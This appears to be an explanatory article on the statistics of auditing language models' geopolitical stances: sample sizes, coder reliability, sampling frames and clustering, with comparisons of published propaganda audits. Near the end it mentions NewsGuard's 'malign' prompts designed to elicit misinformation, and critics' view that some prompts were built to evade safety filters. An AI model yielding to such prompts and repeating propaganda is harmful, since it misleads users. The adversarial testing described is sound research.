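# How many questions it takes to characterize a language model's geopolitical stance

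## What a geopolitical stance audit is

A geopolitical stance audit asks a language model a set of questions and infers from the answers whether the model favours one country or bloc. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Developers first train them on a very large body of text to continue a passage word by word, then train them further to behave as assistants. A model has no voting record or party membership to examine, so an auditor who wants to know whether it favours the United States or China has little choice but to question it and score the answers.

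In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the previous week, as Chupilkin notes in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026). Academics, journalists and think tanks all audit language models' geopolitical stances, and their audits use quite different questions. Chupilkin had models rate their agreement with opposing statements about Russia's war in Ukraine. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an agree-or-disagree format for disputes between the United States and China, while *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covered only Taiwan's sovereignty. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) described hypothetical violations of international law, swapped the names of the aggressor and the target, and compared the model's two analyses.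 For the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI had models choose between courses of action in foreign policy scenarios.

Journalists tend to test models for falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions drawn from false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed. A contributor to the Kyiv Independent asked models about well-documented facts of the war in Ukraine. Getting a fact wrong is not quite the same as taking a position on whether sanctions are justified, but both kinds of test can lead to claims about which side a model favors.

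### One question, from wording to average

A question is one proposition or task about one geopolitical issue, however many ways the auditor phrases it. For example, Guey and colleagues use the proposition that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability across the strait than to undermine it. A wording is one complete phrasing of a question, including its instructions and answer format. One possible wording begins with "How would you answer the question below correctly?", followed by the proposition, four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and an instruction to choose only from those options. If the auditor changes the opening to "In your opinion, what is the right answer", that is a new wording of the same question.

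Suppose the model replies "Agree". The auditor converts this single response into a stance score, a position on a scale between the two sides. On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), "agree" scores +1 here because the proposition favours the American position. "Strongly disagree" would score −2, and a reply that declines to take a side usually scores 0. If the proposition had been the reverse, that the commitment would mostly undermine stability, "agree" would have scored −1.

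The auditor now repeats the question, with the same wording and settings, and this time the model may reply "Disagree". Replies can differ because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose each option is a single word, and the model gives "agree" 60%, "strongly agree" 20% and "disagree" 20%. At temperature 1, the replies come out in roughly those proportions. At 0.5, the software squares the three probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, so "agree" rises to about 82% and the other two fall to about 9% each. At 0, it should choose "agree" every time, though commercial services still vary a little. The expected score rises from +0.8 at temperature 1 to +1 at temperature 0, although the model is the same.

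At temperature 1, 100 repeats of a question might produce 60 answers scored +1, 20 scored +2 and 20 scored −1, for an average of +0.8. Another 100 would give a slightly different average. The standard error is the typical distance between such an average and the true average, meaning the one that endless repetition would give. It equals the standard deviation (roughly, how far single scores lie from their average, here about 1) divided by the square root of the number of scores, which gives 1/√100, or 0.1. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the measured average, so from +0.6 to +1.0. About 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true average.

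Questions about Taiwan alone are weak evidence of a lean towards a bloc, so the auditor adds six more issues. An invented model averages +0.8 on Taiwan, −0.6 on tariffs, +0.5 on the South China Sea, +0.9 on Xinjiang, +0.2 on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, +1.1 on semiconductors and −0.8 on alternatives to the dollar. The overall average is +0.30. If the seven questions are a sample from a wider set, the standard error now depends on the spread between questions. Their standard deviation is 0.74, and dividing by √7 gives a standard error of 0.28. With only seven questions, the multiplier is about 2.45 rather than 2, so the 95% interval runs from −0.39 to +0.99. A model with a mild lean towards China could have produced these averages, so the auditor can't conclude that this one is pro-American.

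### Coders, reliability and validity

Scoring is mechanical when the model picks one of the options. Often, though, it writes three paragraphs instead, saying that a formal commitment would strengthen deterrence but might provoke Beijing. The person or model that scores such an answer is called a coder, and a language model in that role is called a judge model. One coder may decide that the answer mainly makes the point about deterrence and give it +1, while another may consider it balanced and give it 0. If two coders score 100 answers and give the same score to 90 of them, they agree 90% of the time.

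Agreement of this sort is one part of reliability, which is how similar a result would be with other acceptable questions, wordings, repeats and coders. A result can be reliable in one of these respects and unreliable in another. If seven US–China questions gave the invented model +0.3 every time but a second set of seven gave −0.2, the sign of the conclusion would depend on the choice of questions. High reliability also does not show that a judge is good. In a pilot in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge model scored the same 20 responses twice and gave identical scores, for a perfect reliability coefficient of 1.000. A bad judge would get the same coefficient if it repeated its scores exactly.

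Validity is whether the score measures the intended stance. A model that agrees with whatever proposition it reads, a tendency known as acquiescence, would score +1 on the Taiwan question in all 100 repeats, with a standard error of zero. Given the reverse proposition, it would agree again and score −1, bringing the average to 0, because the original +1 came from acquiescence rather than a stance on Taiwan.

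Agreement among coders does not show that their scores are valid either. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated scores for 120 short written requests and deliberately biased the judge models toward longer ones, adding 0.23 of a point on a scale from 0 to 5 for each standard deviation of extra words. The judges' combined scores still passed every conventional test of agreement with the simulated human raters. Only a separate check on length revealed the bias.

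### What a single score contains

All of this fits in one line:

score = the model's general lean + its particular reaction to this question + the effect of the wording + the effect of the coder + chance

Suppose a free-text answer on Taiwan scores +1. That score might be the sum of +0.2 from the model's general lean, +0.5 because the model is unusually pro-American on Taiwan, −0.1 from the wording, +0.2 from a coder who tends to give high scores, and +0.2 from chance. The auditor sees only the total but wants to know the general lean.

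An auditor estimates the stance by averaging over questions, wordings, repeats and coders. Each has its own sample size, and increasing it reduces only the error from that source. If the auditor goes from 100 repeats to 10,000, the chance error in the Taiwan average falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but the wording still lowers the average by 0.1 and the coder still raises it by 0.2. Adding several thousand questions largely cancels the model's particular reactions to single questions, but a generous coder who adds 0.2 to every answer still adds 0.2 to the average. Lowering the temperature makes repeats agree more with one another but, as Kishore points out, doesn't change the effect of the wording.

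Adding questions reduces some wording effects, because a clumsy phrase in one question matters less among many. It cannot reduce the effects of features that all the questions share, such as an answer format with no middle option or a single judge model.

Kishore's simulation uses the generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of observed differences that is real rather than measurement error. Kishore's example compares written requests, whereas a stance audit compares models. With one judge model, one wording of the scoring instructions and one repeat, the coefficient was 0.74. Five repeats raised it only to 0.78. Four calls spread over two wordings and two judge models raised it to 0.88 and cost less than the five repeats. Kishore chose the simulation's variances, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not describe any actual model.

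*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analyses 350,000 judgments that real judge models made about the quality of models' answers. It writes a score as a similar sum, with extra terms for combinations, such as a judge's generosity to a particular model. The term for that generosity shrinks only as judges are added. On the test set MT-Bench, a single judge scoring answers one at a time could not reach a coefficient of 0.8, however many questions were used.

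How much this matters in practice varies. The limit for MT-Bench was 0.60 when Anand allowed for nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and just under 0.80 with six current ones. The other three test sets exceeded 0.8 with the current judges. When the judges compared two answers side by side, the limit rose to 0.986 and one judge was enough. Political stance may behave differently from answer quality, but in both cases asking more questions does not reduce error that comes from the coder.

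### Questions and responses in recent audits

The largest number an audit reports is usually its count of responses, which can be high even when the audit uses few questions. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) criticise earlier propaganda audits for using few questions, not making clear how they built them, and leaving out important sources of uncertainty. Their system generates questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports, and they give its scale in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026).

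| Audit | Distinct questions | Responses | What multiplied the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv Independent | 7 | 126, if each was asked once | 6 models, 3 languages |
| Guey and colleagues | 7 topics | 19,712 | 11 models, 2 languages, a reverse of each proposition, 64 repeats |
| Chupilkin | 20 statements on 10 topics | 67,200 | 3 models, 112 languages, 10 repeats |
| Abboud and colleagues | 61 scenario templates | 5,600 prompt pairs | 7 models, 32 country pairs, 4 tasks |
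| CSIS | 400 scenarios | 66,473 | several models, different countries in each role |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 | nearly 90,000 | 5 models |

Chupilkin and CSIS collected almost the same number of responses, Chupilkin from 20 statements and CSIS from 400 scenarios. The extra responses serve a purpose, since an auditor who wants to compare 112 languages needs answers in each of them, but they are not independent pieces of evidence about a general lean. Guey and colleagues base their statistical tests on models and experimental conditions rather than on the 19,712 responses, because their 64 repeats differ only in surface wording and chance. Chupilkin states that the ten topics are not a random sample of possible claims about the war.

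Counting the questions in an audit takes some judgement. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested models with 75 questions, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, but these cover 14 propaganda narratives in neutral, biased and manipulative phrasings, so counting narratives instead of individual questions gives 14 rather than 75. Similarly, many questions in an automatically generated set of 6,000 could concern the same few narratives.

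Whether the number of responses or the number of questions matters depends on the claim. The invented model gave 700 responses, 100 for each of its seven questions. For a claim about those seven questions as worded, the only source of error is chance variation in the responses. The standard error is about 0.04, and the interval runs from +0.23 to +0.37, clearly on the American side. For a claim about US–China disputes in general, the seven questions are a sample from a universe of questions, meaning all the questions the auditor wants the conclusion to cover, and the interval is the earlier one, from −0.39 to +0.99.

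NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for tests of ability in a 2026 publication. It separates "benchmark accuracy", which ExecutiveGov describes as performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy" across a broader population of similar questions. The number of questions an audit needs therefore depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. Seven questions are enough for a claim about those seven propositions, but a claim about a whole field of disputes needs enough questions to represent those that weren't asked. An audit also needs more questions when a model's answers differ widely from one question to the next, or when the lean the auditor hopes to detect is small.

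## Deciding what the audit should be able to conclude

The simplest conclusion an audit can draw is a report of the model's answers. For example, the invented model took the American side on five of the seven propositions about US–China disputes and the Chinese side on two. A more ambitious conclusion is that the model leans towards the United States. The auditor may also want to conclude that it leans further than another model, or to describe its position on each issue.

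An audit that only reports a model's answers to a list of questions does not need to define a larger set of questions that the list represents. Such a report can be enough. For example, a ministry that asks how a chatbot describes seven disputed territories may be interested only in those seven.

To claim that a model leans one way, the auditor has to write down the wider set of questions the claim covers and choose questions that represent it. "US–China disputes" is too vague a description, because it could include or leave out trade, human rights and the quarrels of the 1970s. The formula based on the spread between questions suits this kind of claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's 2026 publication, points out that the same formula makes the interval too wide when applied to a fixed list.

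Comparing two models can take fewer questions than finding which way one of them leans. Suppose a second model averages +0.5, −0.8, +0.4, +0.3, +0.1, +0.6 and −1.1 on the same seven questions, or 0 overall. The first model is more pro-American on every question, by 0.30 on average. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.19, which gives a 95% interval from +0.12 to +0.48. The auditor can conclude that the first model leans further towards the United States without knowing which side either model is on. The interval is narrow because the questions about tariffs and the dollar shift both models' scores in similar ways, and subtraction removes this shared variation. If the questions shifted the two models' scores differently, the comparison could need more questions than finding one model's direction. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not on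 the wider population of questions.

A profile needs the most questions, because each issue has to be sampled separately. The +0.8 on Taiwan came from a single proposition about a defence commitment, and one about arms sales might have scored −0.3. Five questions on each of seven issues make 35. Even then, if the errors are independent, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of the seven 95% intervals misses the true value.

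An auditor can sometimes ask every question in the set being studied. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models vote on all 5,555 United Nations resolutions that the General Assembly adopted by a divided recorded vote in its regular sessions from 1946 to 2025. Because none were left out, the choice of questions introduces no sampling error. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions, but all of them had already won a majority, often by appealing to widely shared principles. The figure is therefore little evidence of how GPT-5 would judge proposals that failed, or foreign policy in general.

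### Four kinds of evidence

Agreement with statements is the easiest evidence to collect, but it depends heavily on which statements the auditor chose. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues in the Swedish election. No model mostly opposed the proposition on any neutrally framed issue. The cause could be the models or the propositions, and the propositions pointed in different political directions, so the study does not treat agreement as an ideology.

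*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses choices in scenarios instead. Specialists wrote 100 scenarios in each of four areas: escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void and can either accept the border or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers ran this scenario with ten country pairings, including India against Pakistan and the United States against Mexico. They averaged the answers within each scenario first, so that a scenario with 1,500 pairings counted no more than one with 50, and calculated intervals by resampling scenarios.

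The seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2 72B, dated from 2024, so the results are now out of date. The models differed significantly only on escalation, where Qwen2 and the smaller of two Llama models recommended force more often than GPT-4o and Claude. Testing 100 scenarios in each of the other three areas did not establish a difference. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, later added DeepSeek V3 and found it among the more escalatory models.

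It is less clear whether such choices show a model taking sides. When the scenarios offered two options, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, and no model did so for China, India or Russia. This could reflect support for American power or a view of America as the aggressor. The benchmark measures willingness to recommend force, so an auditor needs a further argument to conclude that a model leans towards a country.

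*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 109 historical events, such as the Korean War. For each event, a model read a neutral description and two national viewpoints, then chose one viewpoint or answered that both were equally correct or both wrong. Each model judged each event three times. On the 14 events that set the United States against China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American viewpoint in 81% of its answers and the Chinese in 19%. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, chose the American viewpoint in 31% and the Chinese in 21%, and called both equally correct in 38%.

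Scoring these choices +1, −1 and 0 gives GPT-4o-mini +0.62 and Qwen2.5 about +0.10. If the 14 events are a sample and each model mostly gave the same answer each time it was asked about an event, the 95% intervals are about +0.15 to +1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.33 to +0.53 for Qwen2.5. So 14 events are enough to detect GPT-4o-mini's lean but too few to detect a small lean in Qwen2.5, if it has one.

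An endorsement experiment tests a model's stance toward a country without asking about the country directly. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, described a shared platform for either customs paperwork or cyber incident reports and added one sentence naming the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter. The model rated the policy from 0 to 100. GPT-5 averaged 80.5 with American support and 66.6 with Chinese support. The policy text was identical, so neither enthusiasm for customs reform nor a habit of giving high ratings explains the gap. Similarly, the University of Zurich reports that models, including DeepSeek, agreed less with the same text when told that its author came from China.

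The endorsement experiment controls the comparison well but covers only two policies, with ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter. Claude Sonnet's penalty for Chinese support was 8 points on the customs policy and 27 on the cyber incidents policy. If we treat these two policies as a sample of all international policies, the 95% interval for the average penalty is wider than the range of possible differences. Chupilkin presents the experiment as establishing that the effect exists, not as estimating its size in general.

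### Whether the measures agree

Chupilkin used the same four models in the endorsement experiment and the UN votes, so their results can be compared directly. The last column below covers the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and both China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported.

| Model | Rating with US support minus rating with Chinese support | Nearest permanent member of the Security Council, 2001–2025 | Support for resolutions the US alone of the three opposed |
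|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 points | Russia | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1 points | Russia | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.5 points | Russia | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.4 points | France | 36.1% |

DeepSeek shows the least preference for the United States in the first test and the most in the second. On the third column's measure, all four models' votes agree least with those of the United States, even though three of the models give more weight to American endorsements than to Chinese ones. An audit that used only one of these tests could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which test it used.

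Both results can be true. The endorsement experiment tests how a model reacts to a country's name, whereas the prompt for the UN votes gave the text of each resolution and told the model not to represent any country. All four models supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food, which passed by 187 votes to 2 with the United States against. Their votes matched Russia's, but not necessarily for the same reasons.

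Even the same votes can give different answers. A simple similarity score gives two voters 1 when they vote alike, 0.75 when one abstains and the other doesn't, and 0 when they oppose each other, then averages over resolutions. By this score GPT-5 is closest to China, at 0.893, largely because both support most resolutions. The table uses the ideal-point method, which places every voter on a line and gives each resolution a weight for how well it separates the voters:

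inclination to support = weight of the resolution × position of the voter + chance

A resolution that nearly everyone supports counts for little, and GPT-5 comes out nearest to Russia instead.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, comparing the general principles they state with their decisions in concrete scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that how well the two match depends on the answer format. When models could give neutral answers to questions about principles but had to pick an option in the scenarios, their stated and revealed preferences matched much more closely. When they could also give neutral answers in the scenarios, many kept answering "depends" or "equal", and the correlation between stated and revealed preferences fell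 to around zero or below.

There is some evidence of agreement. In a crisis simulation, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found GPT-4 and Claude 2 the most averse to escalation, and their developers' later models were also among the least escalatory in the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark. For the war in Ukraine, Chupilkin compared models' answers in different languages with the UN votes of countries where people speak those languages. Across 183 countries, more pro-Russian answers correlated modestly (0.38) with less support for the resolutions on the war. This helps validate the differences between languages but does not show that a model's average position is right.

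### When one axis misleads

On a single scale from pro-China to pro-US, a model can move towards one country only by moving away from the other. DeepSeek rated the policies at 85.2 when they had American support and 84.8 when they had Chinese support. A model biased against both countries that rated the policies at 30 in each case would show almost the same gap. In the test of historical events, "both equally correct" and "both wrong" would each score 0. Llama 4 Maverick called both viewpoints equally correct in 43% of its answers on the United States and China. When the researchers swapped the countries' labels, it called both wrong in 76%.

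A single axis also hides differences between issues. The invented model averages +0.73 on Taiwan, the South China Sea and Xinjiang, and −0.03 on the four economic issues. Its overall average of +0.30 describes neither group and would change if the auditor asked more questions about trade. Chupilkin similarly warns that a model can be close to Russia overall on the UN scale and still disagree sharply with it on Ukraine. If the groups differ this much, separate scores are more informative than an average.

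### What a score near zero can mean

Suppose four models answer six questions 100 times each, and all average about 0. The averages by question and the spread between repeats tell most of them apart:

| Behaviour | Averages on the six questions | Spread between repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate answers | All close to 0 | Small |
| Opposite extremes | Three at +2, three at −2 | None |
| Refusals, scored 0 | All exactly 0 | None |
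| Random choice among −2, −1, +1 and +2 | Mostly within 0.3 of 0 | Large, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 |

Models do sometimes give moderate answers. In the Swedish study, GPT's answers were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 issues. Qwen2.5's answers on the 29 events between the Soviet Union and China also net out to zero, but it sided with each country about eight times, called both wrong ten times and called both equally correct three times.

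Grok's result in *PoliticsBench* (2026) is harder to interpret. The test scores role-play scenarios from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Grok averaged −7.81 over 20 scenarios, which is not significantly different from zero, but its standard deviation was 30.83, compared with 12.98 for Claude. The spread rules out uniformly mild answers, but it could reflect either firm positions that vary by issue or inconsistency. Repeating each scenario would help distinguish the two.

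A model that answers at random can look centrist. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, which scores 62 propositions on an economic and a social axis, in 300 combinations of language, wording and format. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, landed near the centre. Yet 79% of its economic answers were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", and 50% pointed left, as expected from random answering. The largest model in the same family pointed left 71% of the time. When told to be a centrist, the larger model mainly softened its answers, cutting the strong ones from 61% to 21% while still pointing left 64% of the time.

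Publishing only an average can hide refusals. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a 2026 study in which Chinese models refused 30–60% of 145 politically sensitive questions, and Western models at most 3%. If refusals count as 0, a model that refuses 60% of questions and averages −1 on the rest scores −0.4, the same as a model that answers every question and averages −0.4. How to code refusals is a separate problem, but the auditor should at least count them.

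### Whether a model has a stance at all

Some researchers doubt that these tests measure anything lasting. One well-known critique compares a language model's political compass to a spinning arrow, because rewording a question can change the result. DeepSeek's results support this doubt. The gap between its ratings under American and Chinese endorsement rose from 0.4 points to 13.3 when Chupilkin asked for a short justification along with the rating. GigaChat, a Russian model, chose the American viewpoint in 71% of its US–China answers, but in only 14% when the prompt named the country behind each viewpoint. Chupilkin therefore calls the endorsement results properties of the test, not "stable attributes of the models", and uses "preference" only as shorthand for a position under a fixed procedure.

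Some leans persist when the test changes, which supports the idea that a model has a stance. Debevc and colleagues varied language, wording and format together, and the larger models still leaned the same way, although the size of the lean changed. In PoliticsBench, no model's score shifted by more than 8.5 points on the 200-point scale over four stages of role play. Both studies measured left–right leanings, however, and a geopolitical lean may be less stable. When Salnikov and colleagues told models to be Chinese patriots, most favored the Chinese viewpoint in over 90% of US–China answers. That is weak evidence against a default stance, since a person with firm opinions can also argue the other side when asked.

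The dispute is partly about what "stance" means. None of these tests can establish a belief behind the answers, but an auditor can check for a tendency that holds across a stated range of tests, and the result may differ by model. GPT-5's gap between American and Chinese support was 13.9 points without a justification and 12.0 with one, and Claude's was 17.5 and 18.1, so the preference persisted in both models when the format changed. It did not extend to the UN resolutions, where both models usually supported texts that the United States had opposed.

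## Choosing which questions to ask

To generalize about a universe of questions, an auditor needs a list that represents it, which survey researchers call a sampling frame. Pollsters can use a register of voters or addresses, but nobody keeps one of US–China disputes, so the auditor has to build the list, and its contents depend on the sources used.

One option is to collect a year of news articles that mention both governments, write down each proposition on which the governments disagree and merge the duplicates. This list is current, but wars and summits crowd out slower disputes. UN votes come with dates and full texts, but they cover little about tariffs or semiconductors. Official statements let the auditor include any issue on which the two governments have taken opposite positions. Real user queries are the best source for a claim about what chatbot users will see.

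Whether the questions draw on both sides of a conflict affects what a test can measure. The Institute of the Estonian Language worked with the volunteer group Propastop and picked only themes of Russian influence operations for its test, according to AI-Radar's *The Challenge of Disinformation and Large Language Models*. That suits a test of resistance to Russian propaganda, which is the purpose Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes. But a model could repeat every Ukrainian exaggeration without lowering its score. Shabat, Guy and Radinsky used material from both sides in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*. They wrote neutral statements of events in the war and paired each with a Russian-oriented and a Ukrainian-oriented text from news outlets and Telegram channels.

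*IssueBench* (2025), a set of requests for help with writing, has the most developed method for sampling user queries. It draws on five datasets of real conversations between users and language models, from which it extracts 212 political issues and, separately, 3,916 templates, which are requests with the issue left blank. It frames each issue in three ways and combines every framed issue with every template, which gives 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

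The thousands of templates are valuable for a claim about one issue because they show whether a stance persists across the many ways people ask for help. But a claim about political issues in general is still based on only 212 issues. Combining every template with every issue also gives each pairing equal weight, although users presumably ask for some far more often than others. A geopolitical auditor could keep the templates and replace the issues with propositions from a list of international disputes.

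### Drawing from every issue

The auditor could draw questions from the list at random. Suppose the list has 200 propositions, 50 of them about Taiwan. A random draw of 20 would include five about Taiwan on average, but could easily include anywhere from two to eight. If the model is unusually pro-American on Taiwan, its average score will vary with how many Taiwan questions are drawn. Stratified sampling removes this variation by dividing the list by issue and drawing from each part in proportion to its size, so that exactly five of the 20 questions are about Taiwan.

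Splitting the questions evenly between issues helps more when the model's average scores on those issues are further apart. Suppose half the questions on a list are about security and half are about economics. The model averages +0.7 on security and 0 on economics, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each half. The standard deviation over the whole list is 0.69, because the gap between the two averages adds to the spread. Drawing twenty questions at random from the whole list gives a standard error of 0.155, while drawing ten from each half gives 0.134. Matching that with a draw from the whole list would take 27 questions.

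An auditor who also wants a score for each issue can sample extra questions on issues that make up little of the list, then weight each issue's average by its share of the list to get the overall score. If human rights makes up a tenth of the list, for example, it could supply a quarter of the questions asked and still count for a tenth of the overall score.

Without a list of issues, the mix of questions can determine the result. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025), which compares DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, checks whether certain subjects produce a disproportionate share of the propaganda. If a model gives slanted answers to 40% of questions about Taiwan and 5% of all others, its overall rate is 8.5% when Taiwan makes up a tenth of the audit and 22.5% when it makes up half.

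### Flashpoints and trick questions

Many auditors choose questions from their own knowledge instead of using the list. For *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), three of the researchers wrote 28 prompts about false claims that the Kremlin had commonly used during the war in Ukraine. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models on ten contested narratives, including ones about Crimea, "denazification" and the denial of atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol.

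Experts know which claims matter, so the question lists they write are often good tests of those claims. But the lists are a poor basis for estimating how often a chatbot errs overall, and it is hard to tell in advance whether the estimate will be too high or too low. Journalists have covered Bucha exhaustively, so a chatbot has plenty of reliable text to draw on and may do better there than on an obscure subject. An auditor who seeks out obscure subjects may make the chatbot look less accurate than it is overall.

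In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots and recorded every link to the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda. Three questions on well-known claims produced no such links in 96 responses, while ten on narrower claims produced 34 in 320. For example, no chatbot linked to the network when asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim that reporters have debunked many times. When asked the same about Armenia, Microsoft's Copilot linked to the network in all eight of its answers. The researchers attribute the difference to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little.

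Questions designed to make a model fail are useful because a single bad answer proves that the failure can happen, and a developer may want to fix it however rare it is. But these questions cannot show how often the model answers ordinary questions badly.

### The one-third figure and its challengers

The best-known small audit comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 of the 207 false claims the company had traced to the Pravda network. Each chatbot received each claim in three styles of prompt. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" one assumed it was true, and a "malign" one was meant to elicit misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 responses, gave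 no real answer in 18.22% and debunked the claim in 48.22%.

The figure of one third was widely cited. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, includes it among the reasons for filtering Russian-language training data.

In Greene and Shapiro's automated audit, by contrast, the five models' answers aligned with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time, even when the questions were about those narratives. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

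| Audit | Questions or claims | Responses | What counted as a hit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims | 450 | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false claims | 180 from chatbots | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000 questions | Nearly 90,000 | Aligning with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

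Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem "mainly because they lacked scale". But the audit with the fewest questions has the lowest rate in the table, which casts some doubt on that explanation.

### What the number of questions explains

Suppose a single model gives a bad answer to 5 of 15 questions, a rate of 33%. The usual formula, two standard errors either side, works badly for so few questions. Wilson's interval is more accurate. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

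(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 1/3 and n = 15, the interval for the true rate is 15% to 58%. Smaller audits give wider intervals. Euronews (2026) reported that DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of instances when asked in Russian. The study, which its author described in the Kyiv Independent, covered seven facts, so 29% is presumably two out of seven, and the interval is 8% to 64%.

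NewsGuard had 450 responses, which would narrow the interval to between 29% and 38% if they were independent. They were not, because each claim accounts for 30 of them, and a chatbot that falls for a claim in one style may well fall for it in another. Statisticians measure the cost of such clustering with the design effect, the factor by which it multiplies the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (responses per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

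The correlation is 0 if two responses from the same cluster are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they are always identical. An auditor who writes 20 question templates and fills each with 20 different pairs of countries has 400 prompts. If the correlation within templates is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 400 prompts give about as much information as 400 / 10.5 ≈ 38 independent questions.

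Adding more prompts from the same templates barely helps. With 2,000 country pairs per template, the auditor would have 40,000 prompts worth 40 independent questions, the most that 20 templates can provide at this correlation. Spreading 400 prompts over 40 templates instead would make them worth 73 independent questions.

NewsGuard has not published a correlation for its claims. If it was 0.5, the 450 responses were equivalent to about 29 independent ones, and the interval runs from 19% to 52%. Clustering could also affect Greene and Shapiro's audit. But even if their 6,000 questions covered only 100 narratives, with a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to nearly 200 independent questions, enough to measure a rate of 10% to within about four percentage points.

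The small audits are imprecise, but that alone does not make their results too high, because chance lowers a small sample's result as often as it raises it. If the true rate were 10%, an auditor asking 15 independent questions would get five or more hits only about once in 80 attempts. NewsGuard has also reported similar figures repeatedly. Its July 2024 audit of false stories from one American propagandist in Moscow gave 32%, and its January 2026 monitor of false claims in the news generally gave more than 28%. Chance could still produce a run of high figures if only the alarming audits were published, but NewsGuard publishes its monitor on a regular schedule.

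Scale probably matters indirectly. Nobody can write 6,000 questions by hand, so Greene and Shapiro had to specify a source and a rule for turning it into questions. Someone choosing only 15 can do without a source or a rule and pick the most striking questions.

### What selection explains

Greene and Shapiro found a lower rate for ordinary questions about Ukraine than for questions about propaganda, so the choice of subject has some effect. But their rate was already below 10% for the propaganda questions, so something else must explain most of the gap between their results and the 34% figure.

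Even if NewsGuard chose unusually hard claims, asking about them does not by itself produce a rate of one third, at least for the five that Alyukov and colleagues reused. They got 160 responses about these five, which included the story that Ukraine's president had bought a retreat once frequented by Hitler. Only 21 responses in their whole audit confirmed a false claim, so even if all 21 were about NewsGuard's claims, the rate would be 13%.

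The results may differ because NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, not just ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. For all ten to average 34% while these four stayed at 13% or below, the other six would have had to average at least 47%. That is high but not impossible, and NewsGuard did not release results for individual chatbots.

A more likely cause is how the auditors worded their questions. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of ten chatbots repeated the falsehood that he had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and requested a yes or no answer. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters.

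A third of the prompts in NewsGuard's audit were malign, and the overall figure doesn't show how much they affected the result. Of the 450 responses, 151 repeated a falsehood. If none of those 151 came from the 150 malign prompts, then half of the other 300 responses repeated a falsehood. If nearly all of the 151 came from malign prompts, the rate for ordinary users would be a few per cent.
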